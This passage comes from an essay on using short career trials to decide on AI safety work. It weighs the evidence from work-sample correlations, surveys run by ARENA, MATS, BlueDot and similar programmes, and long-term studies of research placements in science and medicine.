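where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. With *r* = 0.54, the number is 0.54 ÷ 0.842 = 0.64, and the chance is about 74%. With *r* = 0.33, it is 0.33 ÷ 0.944 = 0.35, and the chance is about 64%.

| Correlation | Source | Chance of being above average in the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | Work samples, 1998 estimate | 74% |
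| 0.44 | Job tryouts, 1998 estimate | 69% |
| 0.33 | Work samples, revised estimate | 64% |
| 0.21 | Work samples, low end of the revised range | 59% |

The revision reduces the advantage of a good score over a coin toss (50%) from 24 percentage points to 14. The last row is there because the correlation varies between settings, and Sackett and colleagues expect it to fall below 0.21 in about one in ten.

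Being above average is also a low bar in a field where employers can be very selective. Under the same assumptions, someone who scores one standard deviation above average in the trial has only about an 8% chance of being among the top 5% of performers if the correlation is 0.33, and about 9% if it is 0.54. Both chances are above the 5% base rate but too low to justify resigning from a job.

A career trial may predict even less than these figures suggest. Schmidt and Hunter say that employers can use work samples only with applicants who already know the job or have trained for it. Sackett and colleagues agree that work samples generally don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after they start. Trial participants are mostly beginners, so their results depend heavily on what they happen to have studied. Barnes made a similar point about extended work trials. Employers usually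 care most about how fast someone will improve, which is even harder to assess than their present skill.

A beginner's trial is perhaps closer to a job tryout, in which an employer takes people on and observes them for a while. The 1998 summary gives tryouts a correlation of 0.44, but the revised list does not include them, so that figure may also be too high. Four weeks of part-time tasks give an observer much less evidence than a job tryout does.

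Participants can improve the prediction by adding other kinds of evidence. Sackett and colleagues compared all combinations of five common hiring measures, including tests of cognitive ability and structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions. The average correlation with performance was 0.47 using the revised figures, slightly below the 0.51 that the older figures gave. A participant who did well in the trial, a separate coding test and a structured interview has a stronger case than any one of these results would provide. Sackett and colleagues also note that people can raise their scores on work samples and knowledge tests through study and practice, so a poor result partly shows a participant what to learn next.

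All these correlations concern performance, usually as rated by supervisors, not enjoyment. The link between interests and performance is itself weak. Sackett and colleagues give a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.10 in the 1998 summary, and it varies so much that in some settings it may be zero or slightly negative. The 0.24 does not show whether people whose interests match their work are more satisfied. A participant who loved the tasks has learned something about enjoyment but cannot assume that they will excel.

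### How much to trust an expert's opinion

A participant may trust one remark from a senior researcher more than a month of their own notes. LawrenceC published relevant figures from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed people from meetings held before 2021, including 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time on a ten-point scale, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking up what they had done since.

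The average change was 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The researcher's first impressions were therefore about right on average but often wrong about individuals. Most ratings were between 5 and 8, so 1.37 points is nearly half the range the researcher normally used. If the changes followed a normal distribution, almost half of the 60 people's ratings moved by more than one point. The two people now rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

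The earlier ratings are guesses made years later, a weakness the researcher acknowledged. Knowing how someone turned out could easily have biased the remembered impression towards that outcome, so the true changes may have been larger. Some of the change may also reflect people improving, in which case the first impression was correct at the time. A facilitator who has watched someone for four weeks also has more evidence than a researcher has after one meeting.

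It is better to ask a facilitator "What would you have done differently in week 2?" than "Do I have what it takes?", because the participant can check the answer against their own work. They should also ask about the topic and the execution separately. A commenter on *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* observed that many safety researchers think some of their colleagues' work is close to useless, and that it is easy to confuse an opinion of a research direction with an opinion of the person pursuing it. For example, a facilitator who has lost faith in probes may be unimpressed by a good one.

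LawrenceC's examples all come from people who succeeded after bad signs. Examples from people who ignored bad signs and spent five unhappy years in the field might support the opposite advice. LawrenceC thinks most people in the community give up too easily, but also says someone with a useful job they really enjoy should probably stay in it.

### Two people who tested the work

In the blog post *Python & Fellowship Tests*, the software developer who had attended ARBOx describes working slowly through ARENA's introductory material afterwards to fill gaps in mathematics and machine-learning tools, and then applying for half a dozen fellowships and courses.

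Two of the applications included timed coding tests. The developer prepared for a week and did much worse than expected, but enjoyed practising Python. Six applications required essays about research papers. The developer disliked all but one, which was about a paper on how well language models write code, and reasoned that someone who does not enjoy reading and writing about papers is unlikely to enjoy AI safety research. They decided to stop applying for new fellowships "for the time being", finish ARENA, contribute to open-source projects and start exploring careers outside AI safety.

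The essays are better evidence about enjoyment than the coding tests. The developer did badly at coding under time pressure but still liked the practice, so the poor scores may mostly reflect being slow and new to Python. They disliked writing about papers across several applications and topics, with one exception, which suggests that the topic mattered. They were also writing for selectors, during an autumn when they were ill. The experience supports turning away from jobs that are mainly reading and writing papers. It is much weaker evidence against building tools for researchers, which the developer had earlier found more appealing.

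A mid-career project manager got a less definite result. They attended an ML4Good bootcamp in Lyon in 2026 with no background in machine learning, partly to find out whether they wanted to work in AI governance or only liked reading about it. Over seven days they learned how developers train and test language models, and discussed regulation and how soon advanced AI might arrive. They spent the last day and a half, which was set aside for a project of their choice, working on fellowship applications and starting to write about the week.

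By the end, they planned to apply for a European policy fellowship and for governance jobs that would use their project management experience, but they had not decided whether to work in governance full-time or contribute from a related field. This was a sensible conclusion after a week with a lot of discussion about governance and little of the daily work. The evenings were among the parts they enjoyed most, but a policy job is unlikely to include walks, a film or a contest of absurd slide presentations. Spending two days drafting a briefing and cutting it to half a page would have tested more directly whether governance work suited them.

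### Stopping, testing another role, taking a longer test or applying

A participant should stop if they disliked the main tasks even on days when the work was easy and going well. ARENA regards losing confidence that AI safety is the right field as "an equally useful outcome" to gaining it, though participants may take a few weeks to see it that way. They can stop just for now, as the developer did, and it helps to write down what would make them reconsider, such as a new kind of job or a year of programming experience.

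Testing another role makes sense for someone who disliked the tasks but still cares about the problem or likes the people. One commenter on *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* had been fairly mediocre in three AI safety internships, each in a different area, before finding that interpretability suited them. Another wrote that seeing someone do badly in one job usually only mildly lowers their expectations of that person in a different role. The daily notes can help the participant choose the next role. For example, a would-be engineer who disliked debugging but looked forward to explaining the results might try the governance tasks. To avoid testing roles indefinitely, the participant should decide in advance how many more to try, and two is probably enough.

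A longer test is the best choice when the ratings are good but the next step would be hard to reverse, such as leaving a postdoctoral position or moving a family. It can show how the participant copes with slow feedback and failed projects, which a month is too short to show. But it takes time that could go towards other options. The developer, for example, applied to SPAR and then had doubts about spending three months on one narrow area, because they had only 12 months to change careers.

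Participants who enjoyed the work and have the basic skills can apply straight away, preferably while keeping their current job. They should expect some rejections, often based on little information. LawrenceC, who was twice turned down for OpenAI internships without an interview, says first-round reviewers for the AI doctoral programme at the University of California, Berkeley are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Scott Emmons failed to get an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI but later became a doctoral student there.

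A long run of rejections, however, is some evidence that an applicant is unlikely to get in soon. Before starting, applicants should set a limit on the hours they will spend applying and keep some time for projects. The developer stopped applying partly because applications were taking time from hands-on work, which would have been a better test of whether they liked alignment.

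## What AI safety programmes report about participants' career choices

Most of the evidence on whether AI safety programmes change people's career decisions comes from what organisers publish about their own participants. ARENA's measure is the closest to what a career trial tests. It asks participants before the first day and again on the last day how confident they are, out of ten, that AI safety is the right field for them.

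### ARENA's confidence ratings

The average rose in all four rounds from April 2025 to June 2026.

| Round | Participants surveyed | Confidence before | Confidence after | Rise | Overall enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 8.9 |
| 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

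The increase probably did not come only from a few enthusiasts, because the most common rating rose from 7 to 9 in ARENA 6.0 and from 8 to 9 in ARENA 7.0. After ARENA 8.0, the organisers concluded that the programme is a good way for people to test their fit.

The ratings don't quite support that conclusion. A good test should raise some participants' confidence and lower others', and if they judged their chances correctly beforehand, their average confidence should stay the same. Suppose 100 people each put their chance of suiting the work at 74%, and are right on average. They take the invented trial from earlier, which comes out positive for 80% of people who suit the work and 30% of people who don't. About 67 get a positive result and should now be 88% confident. The other 33 get a negative result and should drop to 45%. The average is still 74%. Ratings out of ten should behave roughly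 the same way, so when the average rises in every round, something besides an accurate test is probably raising it.

Newcomers may underrate themselves. ARENA 8.0 took many academics from outside the field, and when the organisers asked participants to reassess their initial ratings of their own knowledge, a significant minority said they had underestimated it, while only two said they had overestimated it. ARENA's reports don't include answers to a similar question about career confidence. The course may also have made people more suited to the work. Participants in 8.0 rated their competence in reinforcement learning at 3.0 before the course and 6.0 after it, and someone who has learned a skill has good reason to feel surer about a job that uses it. That would be a success for a training course, but it wouldn't show that anyone had found out whether they liked the job. Participants may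 also have felt more confident simply because they enjoyed the five weeks.

The rounds whose participants started out most confident had the smallest rises, perhaps because someone who starts at 9 can gain only one point. The starting averages range from 7.4 to 8.3, but the final ones only from 8.4 to 8.7. In ARENA 5.0, two people gave a 10 both before and after, so their answers could not have shown an increase.

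Those rounds also had the highest enjoyment. ARENA 7.0 got 9.7 out of ten for enjoyment, with 21 of 29 people giving a perfect score, yet its confidence rating rose least. Four rounds are too few to establish a pattern, but a simple explanation is that people who are already keen on AI safety enjoy a month of it more and have less room to become keener. High enjoyment shouldn't be read as a sign that a programme has helped people decide.

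ARENA's summaries describe the rating as confidence that technical AI safety is the right career path, but the question is about AI safety as a field. A participant who discovers that they hate training models and would much prefer policy work could truthfully answer 10. The trial would have served its purpose by showing them that this work doesn't suit them, but the rating would record the result as growing enthusiasm.

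### Looking for people who decided against the field

Average confidence can rise by the same amount whether a course led several people to reconsider or none. In ARENA 8.0, the average rose from 7.4 to 8.7. All 26 participants might have gained 1.3 points each, or four might have lost three points each while the other 22 gained about 2.1. In the second case, four people may have avoided a bad career choice. ARENA could tell these cases apart, since it knew that the same two people had given a 10 twice in the 5.0 round. Its reports do not include the number of people whose confidence fell.

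Of the 110 people who finished the four rounds, all but about four had a full-time job lined up in the field, were applying for one or planned to apply when the course ended, by the organisers' counts. Two of the four had not really turned away from the field. One, in ARENA 7.0, already worked on alignment part-time and did not want to go full-time. The other, in 8.0, planned to work where AI safety and biosecurity overlap. The reports do not describe the plans of the remaining two, one in 5.0 and one in 6.0.

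So at most a handful of 110 people left ARENA having decided against AI safety. Selection explains much of this, because if a programme admits people who are already fairly sure, few will change their plans even if it tests them accurately. In the example with 100 people, the 33 who get a negative result are still 45% confident. That is above the 37.5% at which switching is worthwhile, so all of them would sensibly carry on. ARENA's organisers would consider it a useful result if participants lost confidence, but they admit few people who are likely to.

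The answers about career goals are more informative than the confidence ratings, because a change of goal is closer to a decision. Eighteen of the 26 people in ARENA 8.0 said their goals had shifted at least partly, and four called the change significant. But a shift could mean moving from interpretability to evaluations, or from a vague intention to a definite one, and the report gives no breakdown. When the organisers asked what participants had valued most, 18 mentioned skills and knowledge, 12 mentioned personal connections, and only four mentioned career prospects or direction. Finding out whether to enter the field was apparently not the main benefit for most participants.

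Job offers are even weaker evidence. Most of the eight people in ARENA 5.0 with confirmed jobs had secured them before the course, and six people in 8.0 already had job offers when they arrived. ARENA is clear about this and explains that such people often came because the material would help them do the job better. It is less careful about two others in 8.0, whose hiring processes had started because they were at ARENA. The organisers called these "counterfactual placements" in their report, but neither person had a job at the time.

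All these figures leave out people who left early. If the one person who left ARENA 8.0 partway through had answered the final survey with a 2, the average would have dropped only from 8.7 to about 8.5. But one more person would make a large difference to a count of those who decided against the field. The person may instead have left because of illness or a family problem, which an organiser could find out by asking.

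The timing probably pushes the ratings up. Participants answer on the last day, after a week in which they have finished their own project, heard careers talks and had the chance to speak to former participants who now work in the field. The people who will read their answers have also provided their food and housing for five weeks. Few participants who had lost interest in the work would say so at that point. ARENA's staff write the reports and thank the programme's funder at the end, so they have some reason to present the results well, although they also publish plenty of criticism of the lectures, noise and accommodation. Asking the same question again three months later, when participants are back in their normal routines, would better show what they had learned about themselves.

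### TARA's motivation question

TARA asked about motivation instead of confidence. It asked only once, at the end of the 2025 course, when participants compared their motivation to pursue a career in AI safety with what it had been before. TARA reported that 15 of the 19 who finished were more motivated, six of them much more. One was less motivated, and the other three presumably felt about the same.

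Answers to a question like this depend on people remembering how they felt three months earlier, and someone who has given up 14 Saturdays may prefer to think that the time changed them. One advantage over ARENA's averages is that the organisers counted people, so readers can see that one participant became less motivated. That person mainly blamed the difficulty of the curriculum, which may reflect inexperience more than dislike of the work.

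The two people who dropped out did not take the final survey. If both had lost interest, the share of participants who became less motivated would be 14% (three of 21) rather than 5% (one of 19). With so few participants, most of the useful information about who should not enter the field could come from the dropouts.

TARA also reported early results. One of the 19 participants had accepted a place on a research programme, and three others had found part-time AI safety roles, which the organisers credit directly to experience from the course projects. A part-time role is a particularly good outcome for someone who is still deciding, because they can see more of the work without leaving their current job. The organisers thought they had done too little to help the rest and should have guided them towards firmer next steps. Motivation can fade quickly without a plan, and the survey does not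 show how long it lasted.

### Where alumni of longer programmes work

Organisers of longer programmes more often report where their alumni work now. These figures have the advantage of recording jobs people have taken, not what they said on the last day they might do. But most of these programmes are too long or too selective to serve as a first trial, and the figures don't measure whether alumni enjoy the work. A former fellow who is miserable in an AI safety job counts as a success, while one who tried the work, disliked it and is now happily employed elsewhere counts as a loss.

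MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts for *MATS alumni impact analysis*. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were researching it independently. The two groups may be in quite different positions, since an independent researcher might have a generous grant and a clear agenda, or might be living on savings while applying for jobs.

About 85 of the alumni, or 54%, did not reply. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if none of them were, to about 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field seem less likely to fill in a survey about it, so the true share is probably below the 78% found among those who replied.

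A later MATS survey has the same weakness. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes answers from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, covering cohorts 1.0 to 8.1. It notes that participation was voluntary and that respondents were heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful. It also presents their views of what MATS did for them as opinions, not controlled estimates of its effect. Cohorts 6.0 to 8.0 supplied the most answers, and people from recent cohorts have had little time to leave, so the fact that they are still in AI safety doesn't yet show that they want to stay.

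For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided the problem of unanswered surveys by looking through 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships in technical research, governance and journalism. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay calls this a rough indication because he worked quickly, used AI tools to extract some of the data and judged by eye whether a job counted. In reply to a question, he estimated that about 30 of the fellows were at leading AI companies in roles outside the explicit safety teams.

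Clay's sample is also biased, because it includes only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has moved into banking has less reason to list one than someone applying for safety jobs. The profiles also include people who were still doing their fellowships, and counting them as working in AI safety would raise the share. The 80% figure is close to MATS's 78%, but this is only mildly reassuring, because MATS alumni make up a third of Clay's sample and both methods tend to miss people who have left the field.

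Clay also found that 72 of the 647, or 11%, had done another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20% for the ERA fellowship and 7% for MATS. He thought repeating was inefficient, because none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more senior than the rest. One person who replied was less worried, and saw each fellowship as about three months of funding and mentoring that some people need twice. The repeats also make it harder for someone considering a career trial to interpret who stays in the field. A person on their second fellowship may be happily building skills or may be unable to find a permanent job, and an observer is likely to record them as still in the field in either case.

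Other programmes advertise high figures with less detail. LASR Labs says in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a fellowship for European AI policy, put its figure at 70% (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations. Both figures come from material meant to persuade people, and neither programme has published a full report that would let readers check how it counted.

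Of these programmes, ML4Good's bootcamp is the most like a trial because it is so short. ML4Good published an impact assessment in 2026, after using it in a funding application. The organisers say it gives the response rate for the alumni survey, estimates outcomes for people who did not reply and includes the full cost per outcome. They chose the measures of success before surveying alumni, but not before running the bootcamps. They have no comparison group yet but aim to have one for their next cohort.

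ML4Good applicants also agree to complete surveys after the bootcamp, which makes it easier to follow them up. The surveys should reach some of the people who lose interest, who are the hardest to find later. But because ML4Good aims to recruit people into the field, it has more reason to count those who entered than those who made a good decision to stay out, although both numbers would be useful to someone deciding whether to attend.

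### How much would have happened anyway

How much a programme changed participants' careers depends on what they would have done without it (the counterfactual). Even a perfect record of their jobs would not show this. Most programmes that discuss the counterfactual ask participants about it.

In the earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents (a separate figure from the 78% working on alignment) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the result hard to use, because "possibly" could mean almost anything. The answers about timing are more specific. Ten per cent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Another 8% thought MATS had made their publication much better.

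Alumni know their own plans better than anyone else does, so their answers are useful. But after months on a fellowship, they will find it hard to imagine what they would have done without it, and gratitude may lead them to give the programme too much credit. In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. This suggests that many would have found another way into the field, since people willing to do research unpaid are unlikely to give up because one programme turned them down.

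For *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot compared the CVs and career plans in participants' application forms with what staff could later find online about each person, so the baseline did not depend on participants' memories. Staff estimated that 18 of the 342 people with places on the course were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 (36%) were doing so at the follow-up.

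The staff then divided the 105 newcomers according to what they had originally written. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot claims only to have helped these people find good roles sooner and do more in them. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, because they had other plans or none. BlueDot compared this group's original plans with what they did next, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

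This is one of the more useful results for judging a career trial, because those 20 people resemble the ones an uncertainty filter would select. The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for all 342. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, or about £7,500 for each of the 20, and a little more if the course was decisive for only most of them.

The analysis still has no comparison group. ChatGPT came out later in 2022, and the surge of interest in AI may have drawn some of the 20 into the field without the course. Some people may also have played down their interest in AI safety on the form, or left it out. The analysis also counts only people who entered the field. Of the 219 who were not working on AI safety at the follow-up, some may have realised during the course that the field was not for them. Others may have been studying, unable to find a job or hard to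 trace online. BlueDot had a record of their original plans, so it could have looked for people who first wanted a career in AI safety and then chose something else.

Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course programme at BlueDot, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because the topic already interests them, so organisers will never know which later steps were due to the course. AI Safety Camp commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, which tracked 101 participants. Arb similarly noted that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to become much more involved afterwards might have done so without it. The camp published the full assessment, including the least flattering estimate.

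A bootcamp participant who becomes a research engineer adds an engineer to the field only if they would not have become one otherwise and the employer would not have hired someone equally good. Participants rarely know who the employer would have hired instead, but the employer might. 80,000 Hours has partly addressed this for its headhunting, reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it was not otherwise considering.

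Funders should care more than participants do about whether a job would have been filled anyway. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed talent shortages in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 alone, while experienced managers and mentors remain scarce. If she is right, capable people would fill many junior jobs whichever programmes existed. But a participant who learns that they would hate the job has benefited from the trial, even if many others could do that job.

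### What 17 programmes have published

In 2026 an evaluation specialist checked what 17 AI safety programmes had published about their results, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. They used AI to search for the figures, then compared each one with the live page.

| What the programme had published | Number out of 17 |
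|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its outcome figures | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to its main figure | 2 |

The lack of comparison groups matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a fellowship's alumni work in AI safety two years later. If 75% of equally promising applicants who missed out also work in the field, the fellowship has raised the share by five percentage points. If only 30% of them do, it has raised it by 50 points. The programme would advertise the same 80% in both cases. Most of the 17 programmes could use rejected applicants as a comparison group, since they turn down a large majority of applicants and already have their scores and contact details. How to run such a comparison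 properly, and whether to go further and choose participants at random, are separate questions.

Missing response rates are easier to fix. A programme that surveys its alumni knows how many forms it sent out and how many came back, and can publish both numbers. Without them, "90% of respondents" might mean 90 people in a cohort of 100, or nine of the ten people who replied from a cohort of 60.

The audit also found that programmes with more money tended to publish less about their results. AI Safety Camp, which commissioned the outside assessment, operates on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million and claims that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or explain how it counted, although its analysis of the 2022 course gave the number of participants and described the method. Ryan Kidd of MATS disagreed with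 the pattern, saying that MATS has the most money of these programmes and tries to share a lot of data. He also suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise funds, while richer programmes had less need to persuade anyone.

The table covers only what programmes had made public, so an organisation could have good unpublished evidence and still score nothing. Without a comparison group, outsiders cannot tell how much a programme helps people, and perhaps its staff cannot either, but this is not evidence that the programme fails to help.

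### How the programmes and others replied

Kidd's main reply was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants, and he doubts that they have better options, since people who could get a permanent job straight away would presumably take it. This fairly describes why someone joins a fellowship, but it doesn't show whether they would have found a job without one in three months, or later, or never. The auditor agreed that speed has value and thought it would be easy to study, because the time until someone's first job in the field is simple to observe.

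Speed also matters for career trials, although none of the replies discussed them. Someone who learns in four weeks that they dislike research, rather than after two years of a doctorate, saves almost two years. An organiser who measures only how quickly people enter the field will miss this saving.

Other people who replied pointed out that programmes do some of employers' screening for them. A small organisation with hundreds of applicants can give extra attention to those who got into a competitive fellowship and did well there. This saves the employer time and reduces hiring mistakes, even if every fellow would have entered the field anyway. The auditor accepted this and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. A private trial deliberately gives up this benefit so that participants can speak freely.

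Programmes may also have effects that placement rates don't measure. MATS cites Marius Hobbhahn, who said that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he leads, would not exist without the programme. Someone who has selected participants for ML4Good wrote that, as a rough impression, the best three people in a group of 15 often seem to achieve more than the other 12 combined. On that view, organisers should focus on helping those three. The auditor replied that the most impressive people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to someone who only just got in. Neither had data to settle the question. Either way, an organiser who thinks mostly about the top three will pay little attention to whether the person in twelfth place was right to leave.

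Kidd also said that better evaluations exist but are not public. He said the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which also funds ARENA, has carried out several very detailed investigations of MATS, and he expects it has done the same for its other large grantees. He thought these might be better than an independent study, because judging the value of safety research takes specialist knowledge that few outside evaluators have. Other commenters doubted this. They argued that comparing funding options, as a grantmaker does, is different from measuring what a programme causes, and that few AI safety specialists have trained in evaluation.

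Even if both are right about expertise, the unpublished reports are of no use to most people, because applicants deciding whether to spend five weeks or three months on a programme cannot read them, and neither can organisers who want to copy what works. A funder's report might not help an undecided applicant much anyway, because the funder mainly wants to know how much useful research a programme leads to, while the applicant wants to know how people like them felt about the work a year later.

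Coefficient Giving has noticed that the organisations applying to it track their results in very different ways, and has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards. If the project goes ahead, Coefficient Giving could also ask every programme to report how many participants finished less sure about the field than when they started. Organisers with before-and-after surveys could work this out in an afternoon.

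## What research placements in other fields show

The 17 programmes in that audit had published no comparison groups, so the nearest evidence on whether trying research changes people's careers comes from science and medicine. Universities and government laboratories in those fields have long let students and young doctors do real research for a limited period, and some researchers have followed the participants for years. Brief placements appear mostly to confirm plans that people already had, while lasting changes follow longer placements with a mentor. This pattern reflects who signs up and who decides to stay, as well as the placement's length.

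### Undergraduates after a summer of research

*Survey of Undergraduate Research Experiences (SURE)* (Lopatto, 2004) covered 1,135 students from 41 universities and colleges who had just spent a summer doing research, mostly in the life sciences. About 74% of eligible students replied. There was no comparison group. Students answered a question about how the summer had affected their plans for postgraduate education.

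| Answer | Students | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Had a plan, and it has not changed | 641 | 56.5% |
| The research confirmed a plan they were considering | 307 | 27.0% |
| The research turned them towards postgraduate education | 40 | 3.5% |
| The research turned them away from it | 51 | 4.5% |
| Still have no plan | 49 | 4.3% |

The other 47 gave no answer. More than four in five students finished with the same plan they had started with, and slightly more turned away from further study than towards it.

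Students who arrived without a plan for postgraduate education changed course far more often than students who arrived with one. According to Lopatto, 40 students who had no such plans beforehand turned towards postgraduate education, and another 49 still had no plans after the summer. That means 45% of the 89 who arrived without a plan left with one, while only about 5% of the 999 who arrived with a plan dropped it. Most students who sign up already have a plan, which may be why a summer of research seems to do little more than confirm plans. The group of 89 is small, and students described their earlier plans only after the summer. Having no plan for a doctorate is also different from being torn about one. Still, the difference is some support for giving trial places to undecided people.

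Only about a third of the students were new to research, and many of the others had probably already found out whether they liked it. The question also covered every kind of postgraduate education. The most common plan was medical school, at 22%, so for many students a confirmed plan was not a plan to do research.

The 51 who turned away gave the lowest average ratings of any group Lopatto reported for 15 of 20 possible benefits, such as learning laboratory techniques. But they rated the summer's help in clarifying their career path at 3.76 out of 5, above the overall average of 3.42, so a disappointing summer can evidently still help someone choose a career. They also rated their supervisors less favourably than the 40 who turned towards further study did, so some may have been put off by their supervisor rather than by research.

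Universities were supposed to send the survey straight after the closing symposium, when students were probably most enthusiastic. Lopatto (2007), in *Undergraduate Research Experiences Support Science Career Decisions and Active Learning*, repeated the survey and added a follow-up nine months later. Again, most students began or kept plans for postgraduate science and a small group gave them up. So the first result was probably not a fluke, although nine months is too soon to see what careers people ended up in.

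### Why other surveys found bigger changes

Russell (2007) reported a much more encouraging result from four web surveys that the research institute SRI International ran between 2003 and 2005, with almost 15,000 respondents. Interest in a scientific or technical career rose for 68%, stayed the same for 24% and fell for 8%.

Most of the disagreement with Lopatto probably comes from differences in the questions. A student who already intended to do a doctorate, and now wants to do one even more, has become more interested but has not changed plans. The shares of students who moved away from science are fairly close, at 4.5% and 8%. An organiser who asks about interest or confidence, as ARENA does, can expect more flattering answers than one who asks what participants now intend to do.

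The type of student also seems to matter. Studies at liberal arts colleges have tended to find that research confirms existing goals, while studies at other institutions have more often found that it introduces students to the idea of graduate school. In *Early access to science research opportunities*, which describes a summer geoscience programme for community college students, 56% of the 54 participants wrote of a real interest in attending graduate school. Some had realised that it was feasible for them, or felt less intimidated by research. A trial might similarly show a newcomer to AI safety who knows nobody in the field that the work is feasible for them, which could affect their decision as much as whether they enjoyed the tasks.

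The largest shift in students' plans after a short placement comes from a summer programme at Loma Linda University in California. *Underrepresented Minority High School and College Students Report STEM-Pipeline Sustaining Gains* compares 91 students' applications with their exit surveys. Before the summer, 50 intended to take an ordinary medical degree. Afterwards 24 did, and more students than before wanted to combine medicine with a research doctorate.

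This is weak evidence against the idea that short placements only confirm existing plans. There was no comparison group, and the students gave their second answer as they left a programme meant to interest them in research. Some were still at school, and it is easy to report a new plan years before having to act on it.

### Students who did research and similar students who did not

Two American studies published in 2018 used comparison groups. They give different impressions of how much a single summer can do.

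One of them concerned summer placements funded by the National Science Foundation. The University of Washington (2018) reported that participants were 48% more likely to pursue doctorates in science or technology than demographically matched unsuccessful applicants. This is a relative difference, so if 20% of the unsuccessful applicants went on to a doctorate, about 30% of the participants would have done so. Demographic matching also leaves out much of what selectors look for. If selectors chose the more able or more determined applicants, some of the gap would have appeared without any placement.

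The other study, *Undergraduate Research Experiences Broaden Diversity in the Scientific Workforce* (Hernandez, Woodcock and colleagues, 2018), followed science students from underrepresented groups at several institutions for ten years. It matched students who did research with similar students who did none, using propensity scores, which estimate from a student's background how likely they were to do research.

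Hernandez and colleagues found that research experience made students more likely to stay in science only when they had worked with a faculty mentor for at least ten hours a week over two or more semesters or summers. These students were significantly more likely to graduate in a science-related subject and to get into a related graduate programme. Six years after graduating, they were also more likely to be working in science or training for it.

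Two 15-week semesters at ten hours a week come to 300 hours. The four-week plan for a research engineer takes 40 hours, and even a full-time month is 160. If 300 hours is the minimum for any effect, a short trial is a waste of time.

However, students choose how long to stay. Suppose someone hates the laboratory in their first semester, does not sign up for a second and later leaves science. They lower the rate of staying in science among students with little exposure. Students who loved the first semester carry on and raise the rate among those with more. The data would show a threshold even if the second semester had no effect on anyone. Matching students on their backgrounds cannot fully solve this, because the dislike develops after the research begins.

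Hernandez and colleagues also wanted to know what keeps students in science, so a student who leaves after one semester counts against the placement, even if leaving was the right choice.

Comparisons are more convincing when researchers also match people on what they wanted beforehand. *Broadening participation*, a study of two training programmes for science undergraduates, compares 397 participants with 346 similar students, matched partly on their intention to become a research scientist. The average intention was 8.58 out of 10, so few of these students can have been undecided. Even a perfect comparison between them would provide little evidence about undecided people.

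### Doctors who did research to avoid Vietnam

The most useful study for this purpose is about doctors, many of whom applied for a research placement partly for reasons unrelated to research. From 1953, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, took recent medical graduates to do research under its scientists for two or three years. During the Vietnam War, a placement also counted as military service for drafted doctors. People mockingly called the participants "Yellow Berets", in contrast to the army's elite Green Berets.

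Anthony Fauci, who later led the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, said he went because he "didn't have any choice", and thought he would otherwise have ended up practising medicine in New York. The programme was already competitive before the war, with 1,464 applicants for 53 places in 1963. But Azoulay and colleagues note that the NIH could not fill its places in the year after the draft effectively ended. Evidently, many of those who applied during the draft would not have done so for the research alone.

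Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2020), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, studied the 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. The comparison became possible in 2015, when an archivist found the unsuccessful applicants' index cards at the National Archives. The researchers traced careers up to 2017 and lost track of only 13 people.

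After training, 69% of attendees took a first job focused on research, compared with 46% of non-attendees. Attendees had stronger academic records to begin with, so the researchers gave extra weight to attendees who had looked unlikely to get in and to non-attendees who had looked likely to. This made the two groups similar on measures such as publications and medical school, and reduced the gap from 23 percentage points to 17. The paper's summary describes attendees as "twice as likely" to choose research, but that refers to the odds, which were 2.17 times as high. Before weighting, the share of attendees in research was 1.5 times that of non-attendees.

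Seventeen points is a large effect, and the gap was similar in people's final jobs, although the share of attendees in research had fallen to 52% by then. The programme also seems to have worked for people with little research background. Among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, attending increased later publications by at least as much as it did in the whole sample.

#### Whether the placement caused the difference

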